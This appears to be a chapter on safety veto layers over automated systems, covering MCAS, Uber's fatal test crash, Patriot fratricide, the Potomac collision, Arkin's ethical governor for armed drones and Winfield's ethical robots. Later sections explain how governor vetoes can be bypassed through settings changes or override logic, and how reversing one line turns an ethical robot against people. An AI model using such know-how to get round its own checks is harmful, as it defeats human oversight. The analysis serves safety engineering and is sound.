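Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stop producing enough lift. When the reading was high, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. Flightradar24 notes that MCAS acted on data from a single sensor.

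On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. ENA (2022), Ethiopia's state news agency, reports that the left sensor failed immediately after take-off. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.

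Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out its evidence. The cause matters little in judging MCAS. Mechanics had recently installed a faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, so the two sensors may well have failed for different reasons, yet the software did the same thing both times.

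The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. MCAS could have stayed off whenever the two disagreed, regardless of which was wrong. A designer who put "do no harm" first, as the designers of Auto GCAS did, would have built it that way.

MCAS overrode pilots in response to a sensor reading, without checking whether their commands would leave the aircraft recoverable, so it wasn't runtime assurance in the strict sense. Nobody had shown that the aircraft would remain recoverable however often the software repeated its nose-down command, so that command wasn't a checked fallback either. The Ethiopian investigators called the activation "unrecoverable" in their statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

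MCAS is more accurately seen as an unverified controller, with the pilots as its veto layer. Boeing's safety analysis relied on them in that role. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who found that Boeing had followed official US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also not examined the effects of several false activations in a row.

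These assumptions let Boeing rate a false activation as "Major", a mid-level hazard category. Under the usual certification guidance, a Major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The assumption about the pilots therefore lowered the required reliability by a factor of about 10,000.

That analysis was the first warning sign. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if the sensor kept reading too high and the software acted again after each correction by the pilots, and then tested that case in a simulator. The second sign was an earlier fault on the Lion Air aircraft. According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew's defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.

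The Lion Air crash should have been enough warning for everyone else. The NTSB points out that Boeing gave all operators of the aircraft information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. That information didn't change the software, which still relied on one sensor.

### Uber's test car: emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had added an experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90 that Volvo had fitted with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The braking system could have served as a veto layer over Uber's software, since Uber had not developed it and it detected people without Uber's software. Uber's design turned off the braking system whenever Uber's software was driving.

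According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. The recorded speeds imply that the car was at least 97 metres from her at that point. A car braking hard can stop from 45 mph in about 30 metres.

The system classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

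The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe. To avoid violent braking on false alarms, the software also held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, which left 0.2 seconds before impact.

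A rough calculation shows how much this raised the impact speed. On the least favourable reading of the recorded speeds, the car was travelling at 45 mph and was about 21 metres from the woman when 1.2 seconds remained. If hard braking had begun then, taken effect at once and slowed the car by 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 24 mph instead of 39 mph.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to prevent such a collision. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB names this distraction as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

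The operator was distracted and didn't brake, and Uber's design kept the automatic systems from braking either. Uber had held back its own system's braking and disabled Volvo's to avoid false alarms. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision behind it, but this solution left one person to cover for both systems. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car.

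Uber could have found this weakness by listing the functions it had disabled and what replaced each one. Emergency braking was left to the operator, so Uber needed to check whether operators were paying attention. A camera in each car filmed them, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the footage.

Observing pedestrians on the road could also have revealed the gap in the specification. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the same road, which has no pavement there. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, but pedestrians were clearly not rare there.

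After the crash, Uber let Volvo's braking system work while the computer was driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Its estimate is plausible, given how early the old system had detected the pedestrian.

### Patriot batteries: silence counted as hostile

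Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. In the 2003 Iraq war, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a veto on lethal force. The software classifies an object as a threat, which amounts to proposing a target. An electronic check called identification friend or foe (IFF) can then block the shot. The battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The crew can also decide not to fire. In either case, the fallback is to hold fire.

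In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

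Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter, bringing the deaths to three, according to Fox News. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy system.

The British inquiry found several faults behind the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types used worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 signal but didn't have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and could see little of the wider air picture.

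The underlying problem was that only a transponder reply could stop the shot, so the check couldn't distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy. The software also used the lack of a reply as one of the features for classifying an object as hostile. One electrical fault therefore made the Tornado look more like a missile and removed the check that should have protected it. The crew's judgement added little protection, because the symbol on their screen came from the same software and they had been trained to trust it.

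There was a reason to count an aircraft's silence against it, since holding fire can kill the battery's crew if an anti-radiation missile really is on its way. Holding fire is therefore a less safe fallback than it looks. But the inquiry's criticism of the criteria still stands, because fitting them to the missiles that Iraq was known to have would have protected friendly aircraft with little added risk to the battery.

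Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, show why such errors were almost inevitable. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. During the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board estimates that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, even an error rate of one wrong engagement per million would mean two aircraft shot down.

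The Patriot operated largely automatically, which the Board says would suit a heavy missile attack. This was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Board recommends giving operators more control. That would help only if the operators also had information that didn't come from the Patriot's own classification.

The Board says that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, which was an unusually clear warning sign, and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it. The unclassified summary also says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of each incident, so it doesn't settle how much Mode 4 contributed to each one.

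A test can miss a fault, as the Tornado's pre-flight check did. Ground crew checked the encrypted IFF before the engines started, and it worked, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off by sending it a signal and confirming the reply. The commander also recommended changing the cockpit warning so that it would respond to every kind of IFF failure.

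### The Washington collision: no commands near the ground

On 29 January 2025, an airliner on final approach to Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter.

The airliner had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS advises pilots and never takes control, so it isn't a veto layer, but its designers faced the same decision about when to intervene. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory gives an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and the airline trained its pilots to follow it promptly, even against an air traffic controller's orders.

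According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision, at a height of 448 feet. They never received an instruction to climb, because TCAS withholds all such instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The crew had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

The advisory left them little time. Official guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, realise it is on a collision course, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. Allowing for that, they had about 6 seconds to find a dark helicopter against the city lights while flying a demanding approach. The NTSB concludes that they saw it about one second before the collision, which happened at about 278 feet.

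The designers chose the 900-foot limit to prevent nuisance alerts. In early versions of the system, aircraft waiting on the ground set off instructions in landing aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can avoid many of these alerts without such a high limit, but nobody changed it.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each design, varying the errors in the position data. It assumed that pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed instructions after five seconds. The simulations counted near misses, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically:

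| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| TCAS gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa replaces TCAS and gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| The helicopter carries ACAS Xr, with the airliner's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the advice given by ACAS X, which has a version for airliners (ACAS Xa) and one for helicopters (ACAS Xr). Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough on its own. The traffic advisory would have come about 8 seconds sooner, but ACAS Xa currently has the same limits as TCAS, so it would not have given an instruction either.

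The NTSB's executive summary describes the 90% figure as a reduction in collision risk, although the simulations measured near misses. The simulations also replayed only this encounter, so they don't show how many unnecessary instructions a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore recommends that the FAA study whether lower limits are feasible, and require them only if they prove safe.

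The limits of the alerting systems were a contributing factor, but the NTSB lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to the approach path first among the causes. A helicopter following the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to that runway, and this helicopter was flying above that maximum.

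Any conflict between an airliner on that approach and a helicopter at around 200 feet would occur hundreds of feet below the height at which TCAS stops giving instructions. Anyone who compared the route chart with the TCAS limits could have seen in advance that the system would offer no escape manoeuvre there.

There was plenty of evidence of the danger. Between 2018 and early 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month on average. TCAS also gave about 15 instructions a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. But a count of instructions can't reveal a gap like this one, because it leaves out the instructions TCAS withheld. Pilots were also unlikely to notice the gap. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots below what height TCAS stops giving instructions, only one answered correctly.

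The helicopter crew carried tablets with a traffic application that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets couldn't receive the sound, and other pilots from the unit said they didn't look at the tablets when flying low along the river.

### Sort the causes

The four cases had four main causes, and most cases involved more than one. Each cause suggests a question to ask before a layer enters service:

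| Cause | Where it appeared | Question to ask beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sensing | A false angle of attack on the 737 MAX; a dead transponder on the Tornado | What happens if any one input is wrong or missing, and stays that way? |
| Suppression to avoid false alarms | Uber's braking delay; the TCAS height limit | What protects people while the layer holds back? |
| Wrong classification | An aircraft labelled as a missile; a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle | Which ordinary objects could receive the wrong label, and what follows if they do? |
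| Operation outside the protected range | An approach below 900 feet; a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Does the layer work in the places where the danger occurs? |

One cause of failure can lead to another. In Kuwait, bad sensing led to wrong classification because the software treated a missing reply as evidence. Over the Potomac, a rule meant to prevent false alarms set the limit of the protected range. That TCAS limit made sense when the system couldn't recognise aircraft on the ground, but it stayed in place after the reason for it had gone. Such rules should come with a record of the problem they solve, so that engineers can revisit them when the problem changes.

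Neither making a layer quicker to intervene nor making it slower is generally safe. MCAS and the Patriot battery acted when they should not have, while Uber's software and TCAS failed to act when needed. A delay contributed to the pedestrian's death in Tempe, but the British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Moving a threshold mostly trades one error for the other, so reducing both takes better data. For TCAS, that data could have come from transponders that report when an aircraft is on the ground.

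All four designs also relied on people to make up for the automatic system's weaknesses. Boeing allowed pilots three seconds to respond to a failure they didn't understand. Uber's operator had 1.2 seconds once the software could no longer handle the situation. The airliner's crew had 19 seconds but no instruction, and the Patriot crew had a minute but no information except what the software gave them. If a safety case names a person as the last safeguard, it should include response times measured with people who didn't expect the failure, and show that the person has a source of information other than the failed system.

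## Judge Arkin's ethical governor by the same tests

The Patriot battery in Kuwait had one automatic check that could have saved the Tornado, but it failed because the aircraft's transponder wasn't working. Arkin's ethical governor would run many more checks before letting a weapon's software fire. In 2009 Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype and tested it on a simulated armed uncrewed aircraft looking for enemy forces. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within limits.

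### How the prototype decides

The governor sits between the aircraft's control software and its weapons. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the assessment runs as follows:

1. The governor turns data from the perception system, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
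2. It checks that a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and that the attack serves a military need.
3. It checks the identification. The perception system attaches a confidence level to each label, such as "combatant", and the level has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack.
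5. It checks the obligations. At least one order must require the attack, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". An attack that the rules merely allow does not go ahead.
6. It chooses a weapon and a release point. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would do the least damage. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it tries the next weapon.
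7. A component called the lethality permitter lets the attack through or suppresses it. After a veto the aircraft carries on with its mission, and the planning software receives the reason so that it can look for an alternative.

The governor's prohibitions come before its obligations, so an order to attack can't outweigh a law of war. But missing evidence doesn't always make the governor hold fire. It holds fire if the identification is doubtful or no order calls for the attack, but it applies a prohibition only if there is evidence that the prohibition is relevant. If the map leaves out a cemetery, the governor has no evidence of a landmark there and doesn't apply the rule that protects landmarks.

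The governor also recomputes its evidence for every proposal, which exposes it to the retry problem that Wan and colleagues analysed. Suppose noise puts a civilian above the "combatant" threshold in one observation out of 100, and the aircraft makes one observation a second. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong identification within a minute is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Requiring high confidence over a period of observation, instead of at one moment, would reduce this risk.

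### A funeral and a convoy

In the first of two published scenarios, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The team had set the controller to attack any enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack. The governor vetoed it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan write in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that the scenario re-enacts a real event, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor therefore reached the same decision that people had reached without it.

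In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the orders required an attack on convoys. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

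It did so because of a table that links acceptable damage to military necessity on a scale from 1 to 5. The governor accepts no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The convoy was at level 2, so a possible death in the taxi counted as low collateral damage.

The team made up this table for the demonstration, along with the figures for the weapons:

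| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of danger to bystanders | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor's search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose damage is acceptable, so it never evaluated the four Hellfires the aircraft also carried. A Hellfire would have spared the people in the taxi unless the taxi was within 20 feet of the convoy, and four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy if each had an independent 20% chance. The governor minimises the damage done by the bomb, but it doesn't check whether another weapon would do less. Arkin's team meant the search to follow the principle of double intention, which holds that attackers should make a positive effort to reduce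 harm to civilians. Comparing all the weapons before choosing one would fit that principle better.

In both scenarios the governor received correct identifications. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the research and expected it to become possible eventually. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that the rules work as intended when given correct information, in two situations the designers chose.

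### Holding fire as a fallback

Holding fire requires no manoeuvre, unlike an Auto GCAS recovery. A weapon can hold fire even when its sensors have failed and its radio is jammed, so designers don't have to work out which states allow the fallback. On this test the governor has an advantage over every aircraft system described above.

A robot can also use this fallback more often than a soldier can, because waiting for a clearer view risks damage to a machine rather than a soldier's death. Arkin and colleagues point out that human soldiers often claim self-defence when they kill civilians. A robot has no need of that claim, so designers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival.

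This advantage shrinks when the weapon is protecting someone else, as in the Patriot case. Arkin and colleagues do not rule out a robot firing to defend soldiers under attack, and those soldiers could die if the governor wrongly vetoed the shot.

The governor also can't hold fire once the weapon has left the aircraft. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet falls for about 30 seconds, ignoring air resistance. In that time a taxi driving at 30 mph covers about 1,300 feet, so one that was 3,000 feet from the target at release could be inside the 2,000-foot danger radius at impact. The taxi in Arkin's scenario was stationary. With moving traffic, the governor would have to predict other people's behaviour for half a minute, while Auto GCAS only has to predict its own autopilot's flying for a few seconds.

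A guided weapon may be able to turn away, but then the fallback is a manoeuvre again. The weapon needs a harmless place to go, such as open ground, that stays within reach until impact. This is the backup set from the simulation approach, and someone would have to check for it before every launch. The problem already arises with the British Brimstone missile. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which defends Arkin's general idea, describes a mode in which the missile selects its own target after launch, within a limited area. A governor that stayed on the aircraft couldn't veto that choice.

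### More than a veto

Up to the fifth step, the governor either blocks an attack or lets it continue. In the sixth, it plans the attack and can replace both the weapon and the release point, which goes beyond what a safety filter does.

A governor that chooses the weapon and release point as well as checking them loses part of the advantage of a veto layer. As in Joe's sorting program, checking is easier than searching. Comparing one proposed release point with a list of protected buildings takes far less work than searching all the possible release points. If the controller proposed the weapon and release point and the governor only accepted or rejected them, the search could be as complicated as its designers liked, and reviewers could leave it out of the safety argument. The system would miss some attacks, however, when a poor planner failed to find a lawful option.

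The governor also assesses each attack separately. Ten attacks that each put one taxi at risk would all pass at level 2, so the governor, like a shield that limits only the risk of each action, does not limit total risk. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of ethical governors, which evaluate individual actions or short plans. It proposes a running total, which people could audit in real time, of how far a system's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. For a weapon, a simple version would be a limit on expected civilian deaths over the whole mission.

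### Small logic, large inputs

The governor's rules are simple enough for a reviewer to check by hand. Arkin and colleagues keep neural networks and similar methods out of its ethical components for now. One component may adapt the constraints, but only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of every change before the next mission.

The inputs are much more complicated. The statement "the target is a combatant" may summarise the output of cameras, radar and a large neural network. The damage estimate requires the number of people nearby and a model of how a blast travels between buildings. Ancel's condition that a monitor should be simpler than the system it watches therefore holds for the rules but probably not for everything the rules depend on. (Which of these statements a machine can check from sensor data is a separate matter, and the answer varies from rule to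 rule.)

A bigger problem is that the governor isn't independent of the controller. In the prototype, it takes its identifications from the same perception system. If that system confidently labels a wedding party as a group of fighters, the controller proposes an attack and the attack passes the governor's identification check. If this happens in one engagement out of 1,000, even a formally proved rule checker would leave the rate at one in 1,000, except where some other rule happened to block the attack. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation has to add this kind of shared fault separately, and here it would make up most of the total.

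Arkin's design includes a link to outside intelligence, which could supply an independent identification, but the team had not yet decided how to combine it with the aircraft's own data. The maps of protected buildings and kill zones are more independent, because people prepare them before the mission. Vetoes based on these maps deserve more trust, as long as the aircraft's position estimate is correct.

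### Two keys to fire, one to stop

In Arkin and colleagues' design, a single operator can stop an attack immediately, but firing against the governor's veto requires two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, to send separate coded authorisations. The operator also has to read and tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Changing the stored laws of war takes two keys as well. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

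This asymmetry is sensible, but the published logic undermines it. The design combines the governor's decision and the override with an exclusive OR, so an override reverses whatever the governor decides. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses stop. The override turns the permission into a veto, as intended. Then an ambulance drives up and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it reverses the governor's veto, and the weapon can fire.

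Checking for the two keys at that moment would prevent this, but a safer design wouldn't need the check. It would let the weapon fire only if nobody has pressed stop and either the governor permits the attack or two people have overruled its veto. Stop would then be a separate signal from the override, and pressing it would always block firing.

Changing the settings can also get round a veto. Raising the convoy's military necessity from 2 to 5 would make high collateral damage acceptable, and lowering the confidence threshold would let doubtful targets through. Neither change would register as an override, so these settings need the same protection as the laws.

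### Who gains from a veto

Unlike an F-16 pilot with Auto GCAS, a weapon's operator gains nothing personally from a veto. The veto protects strangers, who may be on the other side, and a false veto may let an enemy escape and attack the operator's unit the next day.

In a governor, the Auto GCAS designers' ranking of the mission above preventing crashes would therefore put the attack above protecting the civilians it endangers. Operators are also less likely than the test pilots were to gain trust through experience, because they may never find out that the people a veto spared were civilians.

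The pressure to respect vetoes therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Arkin and colleagues rely mainly on personal responsibility. Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation to use force, along with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept the obligations one by one and type their name to take responsibility. In the team's feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the program presented the right obligations and prohibitions. This tested only the software, and the team left it to later experiments to find out whether real operators follow the laws of war more closely with its help. People who tick boxes every day may well stop reading them.

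The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the interests of the robot's designer and operator make effective control impossible in Arkin's version, and that Watt's governor involved no such conflict of interest. The contrast is a good one, since a steam engine's owner doesn't want it to run out of control.

In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias adds that the military has no interest in a moral module that really works, because impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy. The code would be secret, so neither the public nor the enemy could check it. He therefore wants the module to be built independently and its code to be public.

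"Impossible" and "no interest" overstate the case. The military that declined to bomb the funeral in 2006 had no governor to stop it, so armed forces do sometimes restrain themselves. But the argument for independent builders is strong. Civil aviation doesn't let airlines certify their own aircraft, even though airlines have strong reasons to want them to be safe. A military has weaker reasons to want a strict governor, so outside review matters more.

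### Better than a soldier?

Arkin's case for the governor allows it to make some mistakes. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* summarizes his standard as autonomous weapons performing better than the average human soldier. Robots feel no fear, fatigue or anger over a dead friend, and they can hold fire when in doubt. Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey from the Iraq war, in which troops admitted to violations, reported seeing others commit them, and often didn't know the rules.

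The survey is good evidence that there is room to improve on soldiers' conduct. Showing that a governor would do better also requires its error rate under similar conditions, which the simulations don't provide. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) describes the case for permitting such weapons as a minority view among philosophers, based on consequences such as the number of lives lost.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies the argument to the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It says a drone with Arkin's rules would have had the coordinates of protected sites, so it "simply would not have fired" on its own. The claim is plausible, since a map-based veto should prevent this kind of error. But it holds only if people had loaded the hospital's coordinates for that mission and the drone had located itself correctly.

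The most common objection is that sensors and software can't tell combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch raised it when it first called for a ban, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey has long made the same argument. The article replies that this is a matter for research, and that some cases are easy, such as a large red cross painted on a roof. Both replies are fair, but the second supports a much narrower weapon than Arkin's, because recognizing a red cross doesn't show that a weapon can pick out combatants in a crowd of people in ordinary clothes.

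Critics also argue that nobody can write rules for every battlefield situation. The article accepts this and proposes adding a system that learns moral habits from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could predict such a system's behaviour or reconstruct its reasons. The article answers that people's explanations of their moral choices are also rationalisations after the fact. That may be true, but a learned governor would be hard to verify, and the reason for having a veto layer is to avoid that difficulty. A learned component would do less harm as an additional veto, which could block an attack but never permit one that the written rules forbid.

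In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias objects that two of the Kosovo rules of engagement Arkin quotes conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes an enemy aircraft over enemy territory a legitimate target, which Matthias reads as including airliners. The governor's order of checks resolves this conflict because a prohibition always overrides an obligation, but this works only if the perception system has recognised the airliner as civilian.

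### Verified ethics and reversed ethics

Later researchers built ethical layers for ordinary robots and went further than Arkin in testing and verifying them. One of these layers, the roboticist Alan Winfield's consequence engine, runs a simulator inside the robot. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains that the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions every half second and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous). If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot does what it was already going to do. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, even if that means getting in the human's way.

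Winfield's team tested this with small robots, some of which played humans heading for a hole. With one "human" in danger, the ethical robot diverted it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In some of the failures it had time to reach one of them but kept switching between them, because it made a new decision every half second. This is the same chatter that occurs in a veto layer without a latch, and making the robot stick to its choice for a few seconds would probably have helped.

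Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that they could examine it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events. In a small grid world with a hole in the middle, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that both humans were safe. One never fell in, but the other did in about 72% of cases, because the robot's first move often left the hole between it and that human.

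They then checked the engine by itself, with four possible actions and every combination of four predicted outcomes for each, 65,536 cases in all. They proved that it chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the other actions were predicted to do the same. Engineers could probably prove something similar about Arkin's rules. Such a proof doesn't show that the predictions are right, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine is only as good as its simulator. The engine also looks just one action ahead, so in the terms used for the vehicle and the wall, it checks the constraint set and not the safe set. It can therefore lead the robot into a situation where every remaining option is bad.

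A different worry comes from Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. In their experiment, one robot played a human choosing between two buttons, and a second robot was told which button was right. The second robot predicted the outcome of five possible actions and gave each a desirability q. Changing one line of code changed its character:

- With q equal to the human's outcome, it pointed out the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one.
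- With q equal to its own outcome, it went to the right button itself and got in the human's way.
- With q equal to minus the human's outcome, it pointed the human to the wrong button.

To help people, a robot needs to predict what would harm them, and an attacker can use the same predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Winfield had changed his mind. He writes in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that two years earlier the benefits had seemed to outweigh the risks. Research has continued, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines learning with formal rules. But according to Winfield, no ethical robot was in real-world use as of July 2025.

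The warning applies more to some steps of Arkin's governor than to others. If an attacker disabled the checks on identification, prohibitions and obligations, the weapon would fire whenever its controller proposed to, just as it would without a governor. The search for a release point is more dangerous, because an attacker could make it look for the most damaging point by reversing one comparison and its starting value. This is another reason to take the planning out of the governor and leave it with only a veto.

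Vanderelst and Winfield also consider having the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails. That may suit a household robot, which would then work as an ordinary machine, but a weapon that fails the check should not be able to fire.

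## Sort the vetoes on lethal force by what can be checked

Arkin's governor enforces very different rules with a single veto. It needs a position and a map to check that an aim point lies inside a kill zone, but it would have to work out what a man on the ground intends to check that he isn't surrendering. Auto GCAS had two advantages, which were that terrain doesn't move and crashes are always noticed. Some vetoes on lethal force share these advantages, but others have neither.

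| Basis of the veto | What the monitor has to establish | Resemblance to terrain avoidance | How a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and time | Where the weapon points or will land, and how long it has been active | Very close | At once, or in a bench test |
| Listed places | Whether the aim point is on a list, and whether the list is still true | Close while the list is current | Usually, if someone looks |
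| Status of persons | Whether someone is a fighter, a civilian, wounded or surrendering | Weak | Often never |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive | None | Experts may disagree even with all the facts |

A single weapon may need all four, and good evidence for one of them is no evidence for the others.

### Geometry and time

A warship's gun can often turn far enough to hit the ship's own mast, so navies use a firing cut-out to prevent this. In the mechanical version, a cam shaped to match the outline of the ship's structure moves with the gun and breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at part of the ship. Software can do the same with a stored table of angles.

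This is an easier problem than terrain avoidance. The monitor needs only two angles, which sensors on the gun mount measure directly, and the mast stays in the same place relative to the gun in any sea. The fallback is to break the circuit. Engineers can also test every case instead of a sample. In half-degree steps, a gun that turns through 360 degrees and elevates through 100 has 144,000 positions, and a crew can sweep the unloaded gun through all of them. The most likely mistake is clerical, such as a shipyard adding an antenna without anyone updating the cam.

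The cut-out protects only the ship that carries it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff (strips that confuse radar) against an Iraqi missile. The frigate USS Jarrett was a few miles away with its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, in automatic mode. The Phalanx fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. A cut-out table of the Jarrett's own outline could not have prevented the hits, because the Missouri was moving.

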